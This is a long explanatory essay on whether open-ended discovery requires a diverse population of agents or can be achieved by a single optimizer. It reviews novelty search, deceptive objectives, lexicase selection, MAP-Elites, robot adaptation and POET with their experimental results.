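# Does open-ended discovery need a diverse population of agents, or can one optimizer do it?

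## What would it mean for discovery to need a population?

Open-ended discovery has no fixed end point. It keeps producing results that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. The usual example is biological evolution, which began with single cells and led to birds, mushrooms and people without anyone having set them as targets. Science and technology seem broadly similar. In most machine learning, by contrast, an engineer states a goal, a program improves its score on that goal, and the run ends when the score stops rising or the money runs out.

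Some researchers argue that a single goal-directed optimizer, a process that changes candidates to raise their score on a stated objective, eventually gets stuck. They think a diverse population, a set of candidates or agents that vary side by side, keeps finding new things. Critics answer that one well-built system can hold all the variety it needs. The dispute developed in evolutionary computation, the field of programs that imitate breeding and natural selection. It now bears on how companies build AI systems for research, and on whether one powerful actor could discover more than many actors could.

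### What counts as open-ended

The definition used from here on comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper from Google DeepMind. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be papers, images, game strategies or aircraft designs. An observer watches and keeps a statistical model that predicts what will come. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error when it has seen the first t artifacts and tries to predict artifact number T. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

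- Novelty: for every t and every later T there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Freeze the observer's knowledge today, and something further off will always surprise it more.
- Learnability: for every T, and for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. The more of the history the observer has seen, the better it predicts any given later artifact.

Random static on a television stops being novel once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise. If the television instead jumps between unrelated channels, the sequence is not learnable, because having seen the earlier channels doesn't help with the next one. Open-endedness also depends on the observer. A machine that designs aircraft is open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse could learn nothing from the designs and a sufficiently advanced alien would not find them new. It also depends on the period considered.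 AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world, kept showing new abilities for about a month before the novelty levelled off.

Solving a stated problem differs from open-ended discovery. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes closed-ended work as fixing the task, the vocabulary, the objective and the verifier in advance. Fitting 26 circles into a unit square so that their radii add up to as much as possible meets this description. It is one of nine mathematical test problems in a comparison by Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. An answer is a list of centres and radii, a short program checks that no circles overlap, and a total of 2.63598 beats one of 2.63586. After a while, an observer can predict the next result closely. Hughes and colleagues illustrate open-ended discovery with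 a student reading the papers of a research laboratory elsewhere. A student who knows Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, yet each paper makes the following ones easier to understand. No one could have written a program at the start to score the whole series.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to the definition because an agent can produce novel and learnable behavior forever without getting better at anything. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) describes a rival definition that models open-endedness on evolution and prioritizes diversity. Kenneth Stanley, who has worked on the subject for two decades, speaks of "a divergent search through a space of possibilities" in Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness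 Team?* (2026).

These rival definitions make diversity part of what "open-ended" means, so the need for diversity becomes true by definition and no experiment could count against it. The Hughes definition doesn't specify how many agents or candidates a system must contain. Hughes et al. state that an individual self-improving agent could satisfy it, and they count DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which was trained towards the single objective of winning, as open-ended within its narrow domain.

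### How a search works

The remaining terms come from the theory of search, and circle packing can illustrate them. The *search space* is the set of all candidates that the chosen encoding permits, here every list of 26 centres and radii. The *objective* is the score. The simplest optimizer is a hill climber, which makes a small change, keeps it if the score rises, and repeats. It halts at a *local optimum*, a packing that every small change makes worse, even though some quite different arrangement would score higher. To escape, the search has to try candidates that look unpromising (*exploration*) instead of polishing the best one it has (*exploitation*). On a finite budget, each trial used for exploration leaves one fewer for exploitation.

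Evolutionary algorithms search with a population of candidates. *Mutation* makes a random change to a candidate. *Recombination*, or crossover, combines parts of two or more parents into a new candidate. *Selection* determines which candidates have offspring. It usually favors candidates that score well on the objective, but novelty search selects only for being different from what came before.

Picbreeder, a website that Stanley and his students built in 2007, used these operations without an objective. Visitors saw a screen of images, each drawn by a small neural network, and picked the ones they liked as parents of the next screenful. They could publish images to an *archive*, a store of past candidates from which anyone could start again. Stanley once picked an image that looked like an alien face and, several generations later, found that he had a picture of a racecar. The face was a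 *stepping stone*, an intermediate result that makes a later discovery reachable whether or not it scores well.

### Three things called diversity

Picbreeder also had three kinds of diversity at once, and arguments about populations often slide from one to another.

The archive held faces, insects, animals and much else. That is *candidate diversity*, variety among the solutions a search keeps, whoever controls the search.

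*Agent diversity* is variety among the models or agents that propose solutions. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with a vision-language model (an AI model that takes in both images and text) in place of the visitors. Some runs gave the model up to 1,000 "personalities", each a short description placed at the start of its instructions. With one personality, the model looked for the dry red of terracotta clay and filled part of the archive with near-identical red swatches.

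The human visitors were *independent actors*, meaning people, firms or states that choose their own goals and control their own resources. One prolific user, BurnedDirt, kept to plain shapes and straight lines, while others looked for insects or faces. Nobody had assigned them these tastes, and each user spent their own time pursuing them.

Evidence for one kind of diversity is not evidence for another. Earle and colleagues measured how widely the images in an archive varied visually. A single agent scored 0.614, and replacing a quarter of its selection steps with random choices raised the score to 0.638, so candidate diversity increased without a second agent. With 1,000 personalities the score reached 0.665, compared with 0.681 for the human archive, so the personalities had an effect that the random choices did not. But a separate measure, of how well the archive depicted 1,824 common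 things, hardly changed (0.087 to 0.088), and uninterpretable grey patterns made up 10 to 20% of the images in the many-personality runs.

One research team owned the machines and set the rules throughout, so a thousand personalities under that team cannot show what a thousand teams would have found. Conversely, a thousand firms that all rent the same model would be many independent actors with perhaps very little diversity among their agents. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on routes to superintelligence, points out that a large collective of AI agents could consist of copies of a single base agent under central direction. The report says it is an open research question how much more such a uniform group can achieve together than its members could separately.

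### Who makes the claim, and the reply

Stanley, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune have contributed most to the case for open-endedness. Stanley leads a team working on it at Lila Sciences, which builds automated laboratories. Lehman, his former student and co-author of the book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, also works there. Clune, a longtime collaborator, co-founded the startup Recursive Superintelligence.

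In their O'Reilly essay *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) focus mostly on candidate solutions. They describe a search that finds a precursor to wings but discards it because it does not yet raise the score. They also suggest that full open-endedness probably requires entities that evolve together and set one another new problems. Trees, for example, were a solution to the problem of survival, and their existence made giraffes possible. Such coevolution requires more than an archive of varied solutions, but it does not require independent actors, since one program could run both the trees and the giraffes.

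James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who all work with Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) that the picture of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong". They expect the next leap to come from societies of people and AI agents, as earlier ones came from language, writing and bureaucracy.

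The main reply to the case for a population draws on its proponents' own evidence. Evans and colleagues report that when developers train a model solely to reason accurately, it begins to produce internal debates among differing perspectives, a "society of thought". They take this to show that reasoning is social even inside one mind. But the finding supports the other side at least as well, because the debates occur within one set of weights and arose from training on one objective. Stanley and colleagues likewise accept that an individual neural network generating new ideas might be open-ended, and that the human brain seems to be. On this view, variety matters but doesn't have to be spread over separate agents. Memory of past attempts, some randomness and a capacity to take up different points of view might be enough.

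The reply still needs a demonstration that a single system uses the variety it could hold. The rebuilt Picbreeder offers little support for this. Left to itself, the model kept branching from the same favorites and filled archives with dozens of near-copies of fox-like and fishbone-like shapes. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a summary by the company behind much of the work, attributes the human advantage to recognizing a lucky accident, refining it and then making a larger leap. Most of these runs used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. A newer model might do better, although its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse in the same study and showed what the researchers called deeper perfectionist fixations.

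### Useful, more efficient, or necessary

Someone who says that discovery needs a population may mean that a population is useful, that it achieves more than a single optimizer with the same resources, or that discovery is impossible without one.

A single search that did better with a population than without one is enough to show that a population can be useful, leaving aside the resources used. Such cases are common.

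Testing whether a population is more efficient requires comparing it with a single agent at equal compute. A team of K agents that talk for T rounds makes about K × T model calls, while a lone agent answering once makes one, so the team may do better because of the extra calls. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives an example using data from Choi and colleagues. Over 14 pairings of model and test, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote over the five agents' first answers, given before any agent had read another's, was right 74.7% of the time and used less compute than the debate.

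*PACE* turns this into a procedure. It tracks six resources: thinking tokens (the text a model generates while reasoning), total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools or checkers. No comparison can equalize all six, so the experimenter must declare beforehand which ones count. A team's gain is credited only if the team beats a rival that used at least as much of those resources, and it is ruled out if a rival did as well using no more than the team. Across nine published studies, a team beat a single quick answer in 123 paired comparisons, but in 53 of them the lead vanished once the lone model could sample repeatedly. Six of the nine studies were skeptical audits, so this proportion can't be generalized to the whole literature. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern with thinking tokens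 held equal, on questions that require several linked steps.

Such results are limited evidence about discovery for two reasons. The stronger baseline in Choi's data also used five answers, so the data count against conversation between agents but not against candidate diversity. The questions also had known right answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names conditions under which communication can help: the agents hold different information, an outside checker catches their errors, or they are different models that make different mistakes. Research often meets all three. Comparisons between methods also depend on which resource is held equal, such as money or time. Gideoni and colleagues allowed each method $20 per mathematical problem, and a simple sampling method matched or beat an elaborate evolutionary one on six of nine problems. The sampling method also finished in one to three hours, while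 the evolutionary one took about ten, but the cheapest method may not always be the fastest.

If discovery needs a population, then no single system could do it, however well built it is and however long it runs. Experiments alone can't establish this. It requires an argument that covers every possible single system, and one counterexample would refute it. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) argues that open-ended intelligence requires an unbounded source of novelty and that every physical system is finite, so either real systems can't meet the requirement or the novelty comes from outside the individual. The paper acknowledges that the requirement is an assumption. A population of finite members is also finite, so finiteness does not by itself favor populations, and the outside source could instead be the environment.

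Zhu and Van Roy give something close to a counterexample. They measure a level of reward by the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn it, and they call an environment open-ended if some agent's rewards require information that keeps growing in proportion to time. Their example is an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value. An agent turns on any finite set of them and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. The average value is −1, so most switches lower the reward and the agent has to learn which ones raise it. An agent confined to the first M switches reaches a ceiling. One that considers the whole row at once tries far too many, and its expected reward falls without limit. Zhu and Van Roy prove that a single agent can keep learning forever if it expands the set of switches it considers on a suitable schedule.

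That shows discovery doesn't always need a population, at least under their definition. But it shows this in a toy world where the designer gives the agent a schedule of ever harder targets, and advocates think finding the next worthwhile target is much of what a population is for. It could still be true in practice that, in rich domains, the single optimizers people can actually build will stall where a population would not.

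## Why can a search that only follows its goal fail to reach it?

The best-known reason to expect an optimizer to stall is *deception*. An objective is deceptive if its score falls along the path to the best solution. Suppose a robot starts in a maze ten metres south of the exit, and an optimizer gives higher scores to attempts that end closer to the exit in a straight line. One corridor runs north but stops at a wall two metres short of the exit. The real way out first runs south, until the robot is 15 metres from the exit, and then turns back. A robot that drives into the dead end scores better than one that never moves, and a robot that covers only the first part of the real route scores worse than both. The optimizer therefore keeps the robots in the dead end and discards those that were on their way out.

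Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the finger trap as an everyday example. Pulling the fingers apart doesn't free them, and the wearer has to push them together first. In 1987, David Goldberg introduced the term "deception" to evolutionary computation for a narrower case, in which recombining parts that score well can lead a search away from the best solution (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2018, *Quality Diversity Through Surprise*). Common remedies sometimes accept a worse candidate, or reserve places in the population for unusual ones. Lehman and Stanley object that the same misleading score still guides these methods.

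### Novelty search

Their own remedy drops the score altogether. Novelty search, which they first published in 2008, works as follows:

1. The experimenter chooses a *behavior description*, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did. In the maze it is the robot's final position.
2. The program runs each candidate and records its behavior.
3. It gives candidate x a novelty score, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviors most similar to that of x, taken from the current population and an archive of past candidates. The score is thus the mean distance to the k nearest neighbors. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15.
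4. The candidates with the highest novelty scores become parents.
5. Any candidate whose score exceeds a threshold also enters the archive, so a later candidate gains little by repeating it.

The program uses the distance to the exit only to decide when to stop, not to select robots. At first, a robot that reaches the dead end is new and has offspring. After many robots have stopped there, the next one has close neighbors and scores low, while the first robot to round the southern corner is far from all the others and scores high. This differs from trying every possible robot, because thousands of different controllers may end up in the same corner and they all count as one behavior.

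*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that novelty is not just another objective, because an objective picks out a region of the search space, while novelty depends on what the search has already found. Novelty search still maximizes a number, so it is an optimizer in the ordinary sense, but its target moves as it runs.

### The maze and the walking robot

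Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in two mazes. Each robot had six distance sensors and four sensors that gave the rough direction of the exit, and a small neural network turned their readings into movement. An algorithm called NEAT evolved the networks, starting with very simple ones and gradually adding nodes and connections. One version selected robots for closeness to the exit (fitness), another for novelty, and a third at random. A run ended after 250,000 trials if no robot had got out.

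A second experiment used a two-legged robot that had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as it could. The only input to its network was whether each foot was touching the ground. The fitness version selected for distance from the start. The novelty version represented behavior as the robot's position at each second.

| Task | Runs per method | Novelty | Fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
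| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard maze without two outer walls, runs solved | 100 | 5 | 2 | not tested |
| Walking robot, mean distance | 50 | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search and fitness search both always succeeded, but fitness search needed about three times as many trials on average (56,334 against 18,274). In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the exit was no better than selecting at random. In the walking task, the best robot from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 for the best from fitness search. A robot that has just begun to swing its legs tends to fall over, so selecting for distance discards it. More than 40% of the fitness runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps.

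Both versions used a population, with 250 members in the mazes and 500 in the walking experiment, and identical NEAT settings. The experiment compares two rules for choosing parents. It doesn't include a version with a single candidate or a single agent, so it can't show that populations beat single optimizers. NEAT also protects unusual network structures from competition, so the fitness version already had a way to keep its population diverse, but it still failed in 37 of 40 runs. The results show that having a population is not enough, and that selecting for differences in behavior helped a great deal in this maze.

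Novelty search also depends on how the experimenter describes behavior. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, note that a robot's final position has more to do with solving a maze than the direction it faces at the end. Describing robots by final position therefore gave novelty search a useful hint about the task, although not the location of the exit. The search still found the exit when the maze was divided into just 16 squares and robots in the same square counted as identical, though it took about three times as many trials. But when Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Robots in different places but at the same distance now looked the same, so the search could miss a useful one.

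### From one maze to ambitious goals

Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), extend the lesson to science, technology and careers. Their argument, put together from the book and the earlier papers, runs roughly like this:

1. A search that follows an objective keeps what scores higher and discards the rest.
2. A distant goal lies beyond a series of stepping stones, and the search has to keep each one to get to the next.
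3. The stepping stones to an ambitious goal usually don't resemble the goal, so its score gives them no credit.
4. A search that follows an ambitious goal will therefore usually discard them and stall.
5. A search that collects whatever is new or interesting will keep some of them without knowing what they are for, and so it can get further.

A search that only follows its goal can fail because the steps needed to reach the goal may not look like progress toward it. Early radio engineers used vacuum tubes to detect signals, and decades later ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable computer, contained more than 18,000 of them. Someone who set out in 1900 to build a computer would have had no reason to work on radio receivers. Similarly, people descend from something like a flatworm, but selecting the animals of that time for intelligence would not have favored it.

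The first two steps seem hard to dispute, and the maze shows that the third is true of some goals. But the argument works only if the third is true of most ambitious goals, and Stanley and Lehman vary in how strongly they claim this. In the book, they call ambitious objectives "often deceptive". In the 2011 chapter, they write that "most" ambitious objectives don't reveal a path to themselves. A forum post, *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, quotes the book as extending deception to "just about any problem that's interesting". It is quite plausible that ambitious objectives are often deceptive, but that isn't enough to justify giving up objectives in general.

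The historical examples can't settle how common deception is, because Stanley and Lehman chose inventions that succeeded and then traced their unlikely ancestors. A fair count would also include ambitious goals that people reached by aiming at them, and undirected work that led nowhere. *Review Essay* (kingcnut, 2026) raises the moon landings as the obvious counterexample. It replies that by the 1960s engineers could break the task into problems they mostly knew how to approach, whereas in 1865 Jules Verne could only suggest a giant cannon. That seems right, but it means that the same goal can be deceptive in one century and a sensible target in the next. The practical advice would then be to work out whether the missing steps are known, which is weaker than the advice to abandon the goal.

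The claim that ambitious goals are deceptive also depends on what "deceptive" means. In both 2011 papers, a deceptive problem is one that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not solve in a reasonable time. If "ambitious" means roughly "very hard to reach", the claim is then true almost by definition, and the maze adds no evidence for it. If "deceptive" has the narrower meaning that the score falls along the right path, the claim is empirical and could be false, because a goal can be hard for other reasons, such as a score that is flat almost everywhere or a very long path.

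An experiment by Lehman and Stanley bears on the empirical claim. They generated 360 random mazes in which the shortest route to the exit was between 10 and 100 squares long, and ran each method ten times per maze. The robots this time were small evolved programs, in populations of 500. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than fitness did, which suggests that deception is common in mazes. But every method did worse as the routes grew longer, and few mazes with routes above 80 squares could be solved reliably by any method. If deception were the only difficulty, novelty search should not have declined, because it uses no distance score. Lehman and Stanley conclude that aiming at a specific, very ambitious goal from a random start may be futile whatever the method. That supports step 4 but undermines the hope in step 5 that a search can reach such a goal by ignoring it.

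Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, provides better evidence. Lehman and Stanley report that when researchers set finished Picbreeder images as targets, the same algorithm could not effectively evolve them again. The images were reachable, since people had already bred them. However, people had found all of them without aiming for them, so the sample leans towards goals of that kind. Removing the target doesn't guarantee variety either, as the near-copies in the rebuilt Picbreeder showed.

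Whether an objective is deceptive also depends on what is searching. kingcnut mentions animal experiments in which food lies behind a transparent fence and the animal has to move away from the food to get around the fence. Chimpanzees and dogs generally manage this, and chickens find it harder. A commenter on the forum review makes a similar point about A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that solves mazes while minimizing distance, given a good estimate of the distance left. A* keeps a list of unfinished routes and returns to them when the current one looks worse. The comparison with Lehman and Stanley's robots isn't quite fair, because A* plans on a map, while NEAT had to produce a controller that could drive through the maze. But a single program with a fixed goal can take a detour if it can represent the detour and keep track of the alternatives. The 2011 experiments relied on random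 mutation without planning, so they are weak evidence about an optimizer that plans.

Lehman and Stanley also argue, without assuming that most goals are deceptive, that a single fixed goal can't produce open-ended discovery. The search stalls if the goal is deceptive, and otherwise reaches it and has nothing left to do. This argument seems sound for a goal like reaching the exit of a maze, but it doesn't cover goals that get harder as the searcher improves, such as beating an opponent who is also learning. AlphaGo's only objective was to win, yet Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended within Go.

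### Keeping the goal

Novelty search can also fail, because most new behaviors are useless. In the third row of the table, the maze is missing two outer walls, so a robot could wander into empty space and end somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search fell from 39 successes in 40 runs to 5 in 100. Fitness-based search did no better there, so this result is not an argument for using it instead.

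In *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search*, Jundt and Helmuth (2019) found the same weakness in a more practical setting. They evolved programs for beginners' coding exercises, such as replacing each space in a text with a line break, using 1,000 candidates for up to 300 generations. A program's behavior was its list of outputs on 100 or more test inputs. Over 100 runs per exercise, novelty search solved one exercise 72 times, another once, and the other seven not at all. Ordinary selection on total error solved six of the nine at least once. Jundt and Helmuth attribute novelty search's poor results to there being "too many ways to be novel without being good".

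A long behavior description isn't necessarily the cause. Lehman and Stanley also described each maze robot by 200 positions along its route, or 400 numbers, and novelty search did about as well as it had with a shorter description. They credit NEAT, which tries simple networks before complicated ones. Another likely reason is that walls and physics rule out most sequences of 400 numbers, while very little limits what a faulty program can print. Gravina and colleagues similarly argue that diversity alone is not enough when the search space has no bounds or when the measure of diversity is unrelated to the desired result.

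Meyerson and Miikkulainen responded by bringing fitness back, but only between similar candidates. For candidates x and y with fitness f and behavior b, they define the *domination effect* as

e(x, y) = f(x) − f(y) − d(b(x), b(y)),

where d is the distance between the two behaviors. Candidate x dominates y if this is zero or more. Suppose x scores 10 and y scores 7. If their behaviors are 2 apart, the effect is 1 and x can displace y. If they are 5 apart, the effect is −2 and y is safe from x, although it is worse. A poor candidate therefore survives as long as nothing much better behaves like it.

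Meyerson and Miikkulainen tested this on artificial landscapes. One was a chain of regions, each with two useful peaks that a search had to combine to reach the next region, and a third, higher peak that led nowhere. Over ten runs, selection on fitness alone reached an average best score of 2.55, below the top of the first region. Novelty search reached 6.49 and behavior domination 22.41. When they stretched one behavior dimension a hundredfold, behavior domination fell to 9.57, about level with novelty search at 9.36. A version that adjusted its own balance between fitness and novelty reached 15.68. They designed the landscape to require holding two different candidates at once, so the result can't show how often real problems have this structure.

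*Objectives Are All You Need* (Boldi, Ding and Spector, 2023) is the most direct challenge to the advice to abandon objectives. Its method splits one objective into many. In the hard maze, the researchers divided the floor into 4, 16 or 64 blocks and scored a robot separately for its progress towards the exit within each block. On an 8 × 8 chessboard, where a knight must visit every square exactly once, they counted the squares visited in each part of the board. The knight's problem is deceptive because a tour that misses one square may have almost nothing in common with a complete one.

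The program then chose parents by *lexicase selection*. For each new parent, this method puts the objectives in a new random order and keeps only the candidates with the best score on the first. Among those, it keeps only the best on the second, and so on until one candidate remains or the objectives run out. If several candidates are left, it picks one at random. A robot that makes unusually good progress in one distant block can therefore become a parent whenever that block comes up first, even if its total score is poor.

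Boldi and colleagues compared lexicase selection with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate found for each kind of behavior, over ten runs each. In the maze, every version with more than one objective reached the exit faster than MAP-Elites, while the version with the undivided objective never reached it. With 16 or 64 objectives, lexicase selection also produced longer knight's tours than MAP-Elites. Boldi and colleagues conclude that to achieve your highest goals you must be willing "to decompose them", in response to Lehman and Stanley's conclusion that "you must be willing to abandon them".

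So a search can keep its goal and still get past deception, at least in problems of this size. It also doesn't need a human to define which differences count, since splitting the maze score by time, which requires no map, worked about as well as splitting it by place. But the method still uses a population, and the constant reshuffling tends to preserve specialists that are good at different things. Boldi and colleagues removed the explicit measurement of diversity, but they attribute much of their success to the diversity that remained among the candidates.

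Jundt and Helmuth's results on coding exercises suggest that pursuing a goal and seeking novelty work best together. Lexicase selection on the test cases solved each of the nine exercises at least once, including the seven that novelty search never solved. Adding novelty scores to the shuffled list made little difference within 300 generations. Over 1,000 generations, with a tenth exercise added, the combination did significantly better than lexicase selection alone on five exercises and worse on one. On an exercise comparing the lengths of three strings, it succeeded in 39 of 100 runs, against 9 for lexicase selection alone. Lexicase selection had mostly stopped finding new solutions by about generation 500, while the combination was still finding them at the end. Part of its advantage came from programs that worked better on inputs not used during evolution, though Jundt and Helmuth could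 only guess why.

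## What have quality-diversity and open-ended algorithms achieved?

Novelty search can get lost when there are too many useless ways to be new. A quality-diversity algorithm brings the objective back, but only as a contest among candidates of the same kind. It looks for the best solution of each of many kinds instead of one best solution overall. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the standard example, MAP-Elites, as a short loop:

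1. The user chooses a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few features in which the candidates should vary, such as height and weight.
2. The program divides each feature into intervals. Together these form a grid, and each cell stands for one kind of robot.
3. It generates some random candidates, measures them, and puts each in the cell that matches its features.
4. It picks an occupied cell at random, copies the candidate there and mutates the copy.
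5. It measures the new candidate and finds the matching cell. If the cell is empty, the candidate moves in. If not, it replaces the occupant only if it performs better.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until the budget runs out.

Mouret and Clune call the candidates in the grid *elites*. The grid is both the population and the archive, and a candidate stays in it unless a better one of the same kind replaces it.

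Suppose a user wants fast robots and sorts them by height. The program starts with a crawler that moves at 10 cm per second and a wobbling, medium-height robot that moves at 2 cm per second.

| Step | Parent | Child | Low | Middle | Tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | 10 | 2 | empty |
| 1 | crawler | faster crawler | 12 | 2 | empty |
| 2 | wobbler | clumsy robot with longer legs | 12 | 2 | 5 |
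| 3 | clumsy tall robot | strider | 12 | 2 | 20 |

A search that kept only the fastest robot would have thrown out the wobbler at the start and its long-legged child later, because both were slower than the crawler. MAP-Elites kept them because each was the fastest robot found so far in its cell. The example assumes that no small change turns a crawler into a strider. Otherwise, a plain hill climber would have found the strider too. The example also depends on which feature defines the cells. If the user had sorted the robots by weight, and the crawler and the wobbler weighed about the same, the crawler would have displaced the wobbler.

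Mouret and Clune found a similar pattern in a real search. They evolved small neural networks to detect whether both halves of an eight-pixel picture contained an object. The grid sorted the networks by connection cost and by how far they divided into separate modules. Most elites had a parent nearby on the grid, but when Mouret and Clune traced the full ancestry of four randomly chosen elites, the lineages often passed through many distant regions.

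MAP-Elites also found a better single network than an evolutionary algorithm that selected for performance alone, over 20 runs per method with equal numbers of evaluations. Mouret and Clune suggest that this happened because the task was deceptive and the other algorithm had no way to preserve variety. A stronger optimizer might have done better, and they called their data preliminary. They also cite an experiment by Anh Nguyen and colleagues that is closer to a fair test of whether the cells help one another. There, MAP-Elites found better solutions in each cell than a separate search for each cell did.

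A grid with thousands of different behaviors may contain only a few kinds of design. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that the elites probably lie close together in the space of underlying designs, because high-performing candidates have much in common.

### A robot that loses a leg

A walking robot that loses a leg needs a new gait quickly and can't try thousands of them. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, prepared a six-legged robot by giving it a large collection of gaits. Each gait was defined by 36 numbers that controlled the robot's 18 motors. MAP-Elites sorted the gaits into 5⁶ = 15,625 cells by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, with five levels per foot. After 40 million trials on a simulated, undamaged robot, which took about two weeks on one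 computer, MAP-Elites had filled about 13,000 cells.

When damage slowed the robot down, it searched this map instead of all possible settings of the 36 numbers. At first it predicted that each gait x would be as fast as it had been in simulation. It then tested the gait with the highest value of μ(x) + κσ(x), where μ is the predicted speed, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction and κ is the weight on uncertainty. After each test it corrected the prediction for that gait and, to a lesser degree, for similar ones. If a gait failed because it relied on the missing leg, the predicted speeds of gaits that used the leg similarly also fell. The robot stopped when a tested gait reached 90% of the highest speed it still predicted for any gait.

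Cully and colleagues ran 240 experiments on the physical robot. With one leg missing, it walked at 0.04 metres per second using a standard hand-designed gait, and at a median of 0.21 using the gaits it found. With two legs missing, the speeds were 0.05 and 0.17. Across the four kinds of damage, the robot typically recovered in about a minute, after eight tests. Even when undamaged, it found gaits about 30% faster than the hand-designed one.

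To find out which parts of the method mattered, they removed the parts one at a time in simulation. The table gives the median speed, in metres per second, of the best gait found after the robot lost one leg.

| Where the robot searched | How it chose what to test | After 17 tests | After 150 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of gaits | full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Map of gaits | at random | 0.21 | 0.26 |
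| Map of gaits | same optimizer, without the simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Map of gaits | following the local slope | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| All 36 numbers | same type of optimizer | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| All 36 numbers | following the local slope | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Choosing gaits at random from a varied archive worked about five times better than running a sophisticated optimizer without one. Both methods had the same number of tests on the damaged robot, but building the archive had already taken 40 million simulated trials. The result shows that collecting varied solutions beforehand can help when circumstances change, but not that it is the most efficient way to find one good gait. The final search was also ordinary optimization. A single robot stored the whole archive and used it to pursue one goal, so this is strong evidence that diverse candidates help, but no evidence that several agents are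 needed.

People chose the features that defined the grid, a common worry about these methods, but the choice hardly mattered for the walking robot. Cully and colleagues tried ten other descriptions of a gait, such as energy use and the tilt of the body, and the median speed after 17 tests stayed within 17% of the original. Even six features drawn at random from a list of 63 gave 0.232 metres per second, compared with 0.241 for the original features. People who knew about walking made the list, so a random draw from it is still a fairly informed choice.

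The choice mattered more for a robotic arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. Its map sorted arm positions only by where the gripper ended up. The arm always succeeded under 12 of 14 kinds of damage, but under the other two it succeeded 60% and 80% of the time. The map did not contain the solutions for those two. An archive can help with an unexpected problem only if it already contains a suitable candidate.

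The maps' growth also slowed sharply. In a separate test, MAP-Elites had filled 10,670 cells of the walking robot's grid after a million trials, and another 19 million trials added only about 2,300 more. A fixed grid has a finite number of cells, so growth must eventually level off. It therefore can't meet Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, which requires that something more surprising always be still to come.

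### Letting the problems change too

One way to keep a search going is to have it invent new problems. POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, does this with obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, start with one flat course and one untrained neural network that controls the robot. The program then does three things repeatedly:

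- **It creates courses.** It changes the height of stumps, the width of gaps or the roughness of the ground in a course whose own agent already does well. A new course has to pass a *minimal criterion*: an agent must score at least 50 on it and at most 300, so it is neither hopeless nor trivial. Among the courses that pass, the program favors unusual ones.
- **It trains agents.** Each course has its own agent, which an optimizer trains to walk as far and as efficiently as possible on that course.
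- **It transfers agents.** At intervals it tries the other agents on each course. If one of them beats the resident agent, a copy takes over.

POET keeps up to 20 pairs of courses and agents, and drops the oldest courses when it needs room. An earlier method, minimal criterion coevolution, accepted a maze only if some current agent could solve it. POET also accepts courses that an agent can probably learn to solve, so difficulty can rise faster.

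One transfer shows why this might help. On the flat course, an agent had learned to shuffle along half-kneeling, and nothing there gave it a reason to try standing up. The program created a second course with small stumps and put a copy of the agent on it. The copy kept tripping, and over several hundred rounds of training it learned to stand up and jump. The program then moved it back to the flat course, where walking upright was faster, and it beat the kneeling agent and kept improving. With the same amount of training, the kneeling agent reached a score of 309 and the upright one 349.

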